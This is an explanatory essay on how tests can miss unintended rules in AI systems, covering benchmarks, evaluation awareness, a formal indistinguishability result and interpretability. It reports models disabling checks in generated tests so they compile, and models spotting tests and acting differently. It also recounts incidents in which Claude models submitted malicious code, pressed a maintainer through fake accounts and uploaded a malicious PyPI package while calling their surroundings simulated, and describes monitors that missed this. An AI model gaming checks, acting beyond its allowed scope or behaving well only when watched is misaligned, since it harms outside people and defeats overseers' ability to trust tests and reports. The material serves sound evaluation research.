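A puzzle with a single test grid offers only one chance to catch an unintended rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that can make many grids for the same rule. They used it to build 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tested several open-weight models on them.

The best of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had solved either all or none of the grids in each puzzle, both percentages would have been 63.5%. If its successes had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. The actual 23.2% is between 1% and 63.5%, so the model probably followed some rules reliably and others only in part.

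Some of the failures may come from errors in copying a grid rather than from a wrong rule. The puzzles themselves are probably not the cause in most cases, since in 68.9% of them each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each rule, and in 58.3% when given 24. More examples exclude more of the alternative rules, which may explain much of the improvement.

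A tester can also vary what the model has to do with the rule. The newer ARC study by Beger and colleagues used five such tasks: write the rule as a program, judge examples, invent one, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. Requiring a model to pass five tests lowers its score, so the researchers also compared giving five different tasks once each with giving one task five times. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. The different tasks exposed a failure only slightly more often, in 25.5% of trials compared with 20.2%.

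The researchers made some of the faulty examples for the judging task by mutation, which means removing steps from a program that carries out the rule. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 2.3% of these examples, but 8.2% of those based on mistakes people had made on the same puzzles. People's mistakes often come from a plausible misreading of the rule, so they may be closer to the alternatives a tester needs to exclude.

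### Testing the steps, not just the result

When a system acts in many steps, as AI agents that write code or shop online do, testers can examine the steps as well as the final answer. Cherep, Singh and Maes argue in *Position* that doing so can distinguish agents with equal success rates. In one example, two agents' bug fixes pass all the tests, but one fix adds special cases for the failing inputs and the other corrects the underlying fault. In another, two customer service agents get the same satisfaction ratings, but one asks about each complaint and the other immediately refunds everyone. A tester could detect the agent that refunds everyone by checking whether conversation length depends on how complicated the complaint is.

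They also say formally what such a test must do, with M(π) again standing for an agent's score and φ(π) for the property that matters. A behavioural test is a function B, calculated from the agent's sequences of actions, such that for any two agents

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂),

even if M(π₁) = M(π₂). So if two agents differ in the property, the test must give them different results.

This condition describes a test that would succeed, but not how to find one, and no such test exists if two agents can take the same actions in every situation for different reasons. Conversation length doesn't meet the condition, since an agent could ask more questions about complicated complaints and then ignore the answers. In practice, a measure like this can only rule out particular strategies.

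*LLMs taking shortcuts in test generation* (Bekmyradov, Puetz and Bartz-Beielstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote tests for SAP HANA, a commercial database whose code is not public. If a test did not compile, the model saw the error message and could try again, up to ten times. This doubled or tripled the share of tests that compiled, and GPT-5 reached 99% in one setting. But with repeated attempts, the models increasingly removed errors by leaving tests empty or disabling the checks inside them. Such tests still compile, so the problem could not be seen in the share that compiled. The researchers do not report how often this happened, but when models wrote a whole test suite, the best one detected only about a quarter of the mutants (faults deliberately added to the code).

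### Shortcuts that nobody thought of

One objection to designed tests is that they catch only the shortcuts someone thought of. A model that passes a test for word overlap may rely on the grammatical parts of a sentence instead. Testers can add a test for that shortcut and keep adding tests for others, but they can't know whether the list is complete.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this worry precise. They call a small set of questions a keystone if no person could answer them all correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. In the terms used here, a keystone is an adequate test suite relative to the mistakes that people make, but it may not be adequate for a language model that can misunderstand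 in other ways. A correct definition is usually good evidence that a person understands a concept, but the models' results show that it is weaker evidence for a model.

One reply is to start from the intended rule, as with compression and distinction. Complete test suites for finite-state machines go furthest, because they rule out every wrong machine up to a certain size, including ones nobody imagined. For other systems, a tester can search for failures automatically.

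Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, designed such a test for chess. They trained 24 small transformers on lists of moves, then had them play against a program that always moves legally and tries to provoke an illegal reply. This works without a theory of what the model has learned wrongly. One illegal move is enough to show that the model doesn't follow the rules, so the test doesn't need the probability threshold that Vafa and colleagues use.

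All 24 models failed, but how often they failed depended on the opponent. The table gives the results for one model, trained on ten million random games.

| How the opponent chooses its legal moves | Games in which the model makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The move the model itself considers most likely | 17.2% |
| The move the model considers least likely | 51.6% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |

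A tester who used only the first opponent would have thought this model fairly reliable. A search may find nothing only because it was weak. Even the strongest opponent looks just one reply ahead, so it could miss a fault that needs long preparation, like the combination lock.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper led by Vafa, replaces the search with further training. It repeatedly trains a model on small artificial datasets that fit the intended rules and studies how the model generalises to new cases. A model that has learned the states defined by the rules should tend to treat two situations alike when they correspond to the same state. This method also requires no list of shortcuts, but it measures how the model tends to learn from new data, which may differ from how it produces its current answers.

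All these methods depend on knowing the rules exactly. A chess program can check whether a move is legal in any position, but no program can determine with certainty whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Without exact rules, testers can still change many things at once that should not affect the answer. Scans from new hospitals revealed that the pneumonia classifier was unreliable before anyone needed to suspect the metal token, because they differed in the token and in everything else that identified the old hospitals. That test would have missed a shortcut based on something all the hospitals had in common.

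## What changes when the system can tell that it is being tested?

The pneumonia classifier gives a scan the same verdict whether a doctor or a tester submits it. All the tests described so far rely on this consistency, because testers can learn about ordinary use from a result only if the system treats the same input the same way in both settings. A language model with evaluation awareness may treat it differently, because its behaviour depends on signs of testing.

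The machine that follows the even-number rule only on strings marked as tests would pass even a complete test suite, because only unmarked strings can expose it. A tester who knew about the mark could remove it, and the fault would then be an ordinary shortcut. But a language model can pick up many clues that it is being tested, and nobody has a full list of them. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that an AI agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was. The agent did this despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

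### Accident or purpose?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, distinguishes two reasons why a system's behaviour might depend on signs that it is being tested. The dependence may be accidental, like any other shortcut, or it may serve a goal that the system pursues differently in different settings.

His toy example is an agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal without touching lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent steers by the guardrails and fails without them. Another tries to take as few steps as possible. It follows the safe path when it detects many guardrails, since these usually indicate a test, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. A third avoids lava everywhere. All three do equally well in the tests.

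Removing the guardrails would expose both faulty agents, but the tester could not tell them apart by counting failures and would have to check whether the failures saved steps. The difference matters for repairs because training on layouts without guardrails should help the agent that merely steers by them, but the agent that saves steps might switch to another sign of testing.

### What the indistinguishability theorem proves

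Santos-Grueiro calls a finite testing protocol, such as a benchmark, an evaluation regime E. The regime determines which histories (sequences of inputs and responses) the tester can observe. A hypothesis θ gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the system produces response a, given the history h so far and any information z it has about whether it is being tested. The hypothesis covers every possible interaction, including those outside the tests.

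Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under E if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible set of test results D.

The indistinguishability set of θ contains every hypothesis that produces each possible test result with the same probability as θ. This is stricter than requiring a lookalike only to pass the test.

The theorem assumes that the tester observes only finitely many histories, that the set of alternatives includes systems that respond to z, and that two of the alternatives behave identically throughout the tests but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test within the regime can tell those two apart.

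The proof calculates the probability of one history:

P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) · Π_i P(oᵢ | earlier steps) · π_θ(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z).

Here oᵢ is the tester's i-th input and aᵢ is the system's response. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the inputs and responses, then averages over the values that z takes during testing. The probabilities of z and of the inputs depend on the protocol, and we assume that each response has the same probability under both hypotheses. Each history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and any score calculated from the histories has the same distribution.

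The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the two alternatives agree in the tests and differ elsewhere. That assumption can also hold for systems with no evaluation awareness. The even-number machine and its lookalike satisfy it for the original five tests, but a tester can separate them by adding the string 111. If a system recognises every test, adding strings enlarges the test regime without separating the alternatives.

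The proof also requires the two systems to agree for every value that z takes during testing. A system that sometimes mistakes a test for real use may not meet this condition. If it makes that mistake in 2% of tests and misbehaves each time, 150 independent tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. The theorem therefore applies to a system that never makes this mistake, or one that behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested.

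Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let R be the setting, with testing and use equally likely, and let Z now be everything the system observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of response, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

If the system's only clue is right 55% of the time in both settings, the mutual information is about 0.005 (using natural logarithms) and V is at most about 10 percentage points. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points, which rules out very little. The formula shows why more realistic tests help, but I(Z; R) covers every clue a language model might use, so nobody can calculate it for one.

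Santos-Grueiro stresses that, despite the theorem, tests can still find violations, check robustness to known changes and put limits on bad behaviour within the regime. He doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce a system that behaves well only in tests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries can find some planted faults, even if the system can't tell that it is being tested.

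### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

In July 2026 UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, while describing the people involved as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

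Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran eight models through 100 similar scenarios, this time entirely simulated. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to see why it stopped when it did.

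| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
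| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because the attack looked too difficult. It might attack more often where attacking is easier.

The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) hardly ever attacked. They also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, because greater awareness of being tested could also explain it.

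Anthropic's own simulations also suggest that the newer models behave better, though the improvement is smaller. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These simulations counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The size of the improvement depends on the test, and neither set of simulations shows how often the newer models would attack in real use.

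### Real surroundings taken for a simulation

A model may behave better if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but worse if it concludes that nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's simulations, every model that did severe harm had described at least some of its surroundings as fake. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done if the surroundings had been real. GPT-6 Astra is especially hard to judge because it said in 89% of UK AISI's simulated runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

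But a model can also conclude that its surroundings are simulated when they are real. Anthropic's September report covers four incidents, separate from UK AISI's, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation.

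To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real, Anthropic showed each output from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

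Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes the test as simulated. They add that OpenAI found talk of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, even though that traffic was real use. The recommendation seems right. Some bad behaviour in simulations may be harmless play, but an evaluator who dismissed all of it would also have dismissed the behaviour that led to the PyPI incident.

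### How often models notice tests

Developers now publish some figures on evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. A transcript counts if evidence from inside the model links awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The corresponding figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

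The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This happened most in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. The 29% and the 43% can't show a trend, because considering a possibility is less than acting on it.

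Counting a model's remarks about tests can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of findings about Mythos Preview, reports that the model makes such remarks about 30% more often than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the rise mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model words them.

cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap. In the 43% of transcripts where awareness affected a choice, the model might have refused something it would do in real use, or done something it would otherwise refuse. These possibilities call for opposite corrections to the test results.

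### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly and four colleagues built a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This is encouraging, but it applies only to those models and scenarios, and a later model might detect clues that these models missed.

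Giving a model real internet access makes a test more convincing, but it also allowed the attacks in July. A simulated internet is safer but harder to make convincing. Anthropic notes that messages from simulated people can reveal the test because a language model wrote them.

Asking a model about a situation is a poor substitute for putting the model in it, and can make the model seem much safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the July incident in simulation from a summary of the model's earlier work, adding facts that showed the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once the summary included about four of these additions. In the simulation, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of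 25 runs.

Testers can also draw tests from real use, for example by replaying part of a real session and letting a model continue it. The opening is real, but the tester still has to simulate what happens next. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of replays from a real incident because it so often recognised the simulation. Anthropic adds that when a new model continues another model's session, its next step may not reflect what it would have done if it had run the session from the start. Real sessions also contain few dangerous situations. A statistical guarantee based on them covers future use only if the system behaves the same way in a replay as in the original session.

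### Monitoring real use

Monitoring a system after release makes it possible to observe its behaviour in use rather than infer it from tests. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that controlling AI systems should depend mainly on releasing them in stages and monitoring them live, rather than on tests before release. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, because a system that behaves well only when monitored will always behave well if monitoring never stops.

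This works only if the monitor recognises bad behaviour, and some harm may occur before it does. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. But on another incident it flagged nothing without the model's reasoning, so removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents began.

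### Varying the signs of a test

Testers can also measure whether signs of testing change a system's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. This is a form of metamorphic testing. If the behaviour stays the same, the system has what Cheema calls evaluation invariance. Invariance makes test results informative about how the system behaves in use, but it doesn't make the system safe, because the system can behave equally badly in both settings.

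In a similar test, Anthropic replayed the moment in the PyPI incident when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. A model's statements about its surroundings can therefore change a lot while its behaviour stays much the same. The model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those replays.

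In another of the incidents, the same method showed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission. The model knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Extra evidence that the company was real made little difference: the model engaged with the target in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those with the added evidence. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

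Detecting a difference in rare behaviour takes many runs. If a model attacks in 1% of runs with signs of testing and 3% without them, a tester needs about 770 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. UK AISI ran each model between 200 and 600 times in its 100 scenarios.

A finding of no difference is also hard to interpret, because both versions are still tests. The model may have ignored the signs of testing, or it may have recognised both versions as tests from a clue the tester left in. To tell these apart, the tester needs evidence from the model's output or internal activity that it mistook one version for real use.

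## If two systems agree on every input, can anything tell them apart?

A system that recognises every test still behaves differently from the intended mechanism on some input, even if the tester can't try that input. Other pairs of mechanisms never differ in behaviour. For example, the two-state machine for the even-number rule and a program that counts the 1s without error give the same answer for every string.

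If f(x) = g(x) for every input x, then f and g give the same results on any test, so no score or verdict based on those results can tell them apart. This is why no test can detect an equivalent mutant, a modified program whose output matches the original's on every input.

The limit depends on what the tester counts as output. For example, two sorting programs might always return identical lists, though one uses insertion sort and the other uses mergesort. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and moves each one back past any larger items. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. On 1,000 different numbers, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons if they are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse order. Mergesort makes roughly 5,000 to 9,000, whatever the order. A tester with a stopwatch could tell the two programs apart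 with a few long lists. The tester could also print the list after each step, or compare memory use, since mergesort usually needs room for a second copy of the list.

Running time is much less useful for neural networks. A standard transformer does the same number of arithmetic operations on every input of the same length, so its speed provides almost no information about what it has learned. The tester needs more detailed output or has to examine the network's internals.

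### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. There are only 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, so a tester can try them all. If two networks get every sum right, they compute the same function.

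Zhong and colleagues found that such networks can use two different methods. Both start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each number a sits at an angle of 30a degrees, with coordinates (cos 30a°, sin 30a°).

The Clock method, which other researchers had already described, adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to use trigonometric formulas such as

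cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

which multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. This is why the method is also known as the Fourier multiplication algorithm, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

The Pizza method averages the two points, which requires no multiplication of this kind. The number 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), in the direction 15°. The numbers 6 and 7 also add to 1 on a clock, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, 195°. The midpoints of all pairs that add to 1 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the disc into slices, which give the method its name.

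This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, the strength of the signal from a circle for inputs a and b is |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, where k is 17, 3 or 44 for the three main circles. For two numbers that differ by 26, the strengths are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. The first circle is almost useless for that pair, but the network can still get the sum from the other two.

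### How the researchers told them apart

A network gives every possible answer c a score, called a logit, and its answer is the one with the highest score. With w = 2πk/p, the two methods predict these scores on a single circle:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest when c is the right answer, except where the first factor in the Pizza formula is zero. On the 12-hour clock, the Clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 for both 10 + 3 and 6 + 7, but the Pizza method gives it 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0.97 for 6 + 7, because 10 and 3 are much further apart on the circle.

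Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two networks. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that can multiply information from different inputs. The other had its attention fixed at a constant value. For each network, they measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. The Pizza formula gives all pairs with the same difference the same score, so it predicts a low value. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

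Strictly speaking, this is still a behavioural test, because a tester who can see the score for every answer can run it without looking at the weights. So the two networks agree on every input only if we count just the final answer as the output.

Other evidence required access to the networks' internals. The Pizza method uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either point slightly should affect the scores in the same way. The Clock method multiplies the points, so the effects should usually differ. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the similarity was 0.99 for the fixed-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one.

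The researchers also edited the networks to keep only some of the circles. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and it failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the ordinary network got everything right. With single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

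Two systems can give the same answer to every question and still fail differently when someone alters them, so I can't see the editing result as merely a difference in how we describe them.

 An engineer who shrinks both networks to save memory, for example, might break one and not the other.

### One algorithm or two?

A second group argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) that the two methods are versions of one algorithm. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about remainders. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. One that leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so a number that meets both conditions must be 10.

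McCracken and colleagues found that each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one of the circles. No single group is enough to determine the sum, but the network can identify the right answer by combining several circles. Because the groups are approximate, this also works for a prime number such as 59, where the exact theorem can't be used to split the problem. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

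They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network by visiting all the nearest points first. Programmers can write it with different data structures, which can produce very different machine code, but it is still breadth-first search.

Later that year, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza networks and examined groups of first-layer neurons that use the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and the inputs formed the disc that the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. Their technique can detect a real difference, since networks that receive the two numbers side by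 side, without adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc.

It is fairer to call the two types of network "nearly the same", as the researchers do in one heading, than "the same". Across hundreds of networks, the two types' neurons responded differently by a small but statistically significant amount. The older test based on small movements of the points separated the types more strongly, though not in every case. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded directly to the sum a + b, which requires some of the multiplication that the Clock method relies on.

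Researchers still use the distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) checked networks trained with p = 31 for signs of the Pizza method. A good fit to one method's formulas proved little, because each set of formulas explained 81% of the variation in an artificial example of the other method. Adding the Pizza formulas was more informative, because this improved the fit by 19 percentage points for an artificial Pizza example but by at most 0.12 points for the trained networks. This is good evidence against the Pizza method, but it doesn't establish the Clock method, since the networks with the doughnut-shaped surface don't use the Pizza method either.

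Whether a typical Clock network and a typical Pizza network work in the same way depends on the level of description.

| What one compares | Are the two networks the same? |
|---|---|
| The answer to each sum | Yes |
| The abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How first-layer neurons arrange the inputs | Nearly |
| The scores for all possible answers | No |
| The individual weights | No |

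The right level depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants sums can stop at the first row, while an engineer who plans to remove parts of the network needs to go further down. Designers who want a system to use the intended mechanism therefore have to say which level of detail they intend, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a Pizza network has it.

### Does looking inside settle the matter?

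If outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms, looking inside the system may not either, because several explanations can also fit a network's internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations and count how many passed the usual tests.

Their main example is a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two agree on all four possible inputs but use different intermediate values.

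The researchers tried both of the common ways to explain a network. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then work out what each of its neurons does. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit and 45,543 in total.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its output is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose a neuron with inputs A and B outputs 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if any output above 0.2 counts as a yes, but "A and B" if only outputs above 0.8 count. An interpretation also has to fit the neurons before and after this one, but that often leaves many possibilities.

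The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activity of the chosen neurons with their activity on another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches that passed every check, with some for each algorithm.

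The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one match. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced these numbers but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

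These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one dispensable connection, and so do two copies of the same algorithm in different neurons. A network may also really do the same job in several ways at once, as the Pizza networks do with their circles. Two different algorithms that both pass every check in the same network are harder to explain away. Nobody knows whether large language models have this problem to the same degree, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why.

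### Internal tests need distinguishing inputs too

There are so many explanations partly because XOR has only four inputs (apart from added noise), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, shows the same problem in an even simpler model. The model has two inputs, and its output depends only on the first. In all the available data, the two inputs are equal, so an explanation that names the second input as the cause can pass the formal checks, including checks that intervene on the model's intermediate values. That explanation makes a wrong prediction when the two inputs differ.

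In the comments, one reader suggests limiting the explanation to cases where the inputs are equal. The post's author replies that this would make its predictions correct, but the explanation would still be wrong about the cause. I think both are right about different things, and the pictures of stars and moons show why the difference matters.

Location and shape always went together in the training pictures, so researchers who checked an internal explanation only on those pictures could conclude that the network was using shape when it was using location. Limiting the explanation to pictures with the usual arrangement would exclude the cases people wanted to know about, those in which location and shape don't go together.

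So an explanation of a system's internals is also a hypothesis that has passed a finite set of tests, and those tests can rule out a rival explanation only if they include inputs or interventions for which the two predict different results. Access to the internals still helps a great deal, because it gives the tester many more things to observe and change.

### How much does a unique explanation matter?

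Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to their results. One is to accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, even if others do equally well. This view came up in an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an intervention can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues answered that an explanation found this way can still be useful for prediction and control.

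Another response is to set stricter standards. The simplest is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this did not narrow the candidates to one in the experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Researchers could also require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. Or they could require several kinds of evidence at once, as Vilas and colleagues propose, following the example of cognitive neuroscience. Even so, no standard may ever leave just one explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

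The first response is often enough for a tester who wants to rule out a shortcut. The tester needs evidence against the accounts of the network that would change the decision, not the one true account. In all 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network, it uses both inputs, because a circuit that ignored one could not compute XOR. That would rule out a network that copies its first input, though it leaves open how the two inputs are combined. With the pneumonia classifier, researchers could look for the internal signal that identifies the hospital, remove it, and check whether the verdicts change. A change would be strong evidence of the shortcut. If nothing changed, the researchers would still have to check for a second copy of the signal.

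### Internal methods in large models

Nobody can list all the explanations of a large language model, and the leading laboratories have scaled back their attempts to explain such models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

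According to Lindsey, methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming more practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on them on deployed models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey also says the need for them is growing. Testers can learn less from a model's outputs when it writes down less of its reasoning, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

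*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which trains two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a piece of the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the better the pair's score. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was aware of being evaluated but had not mentioned it in its output.

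The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could contain a false statement and still score well, as long as the second copy can recover the activity from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt and using different interpretability techniques.

### Does the mechanism matter if the answers are the same?

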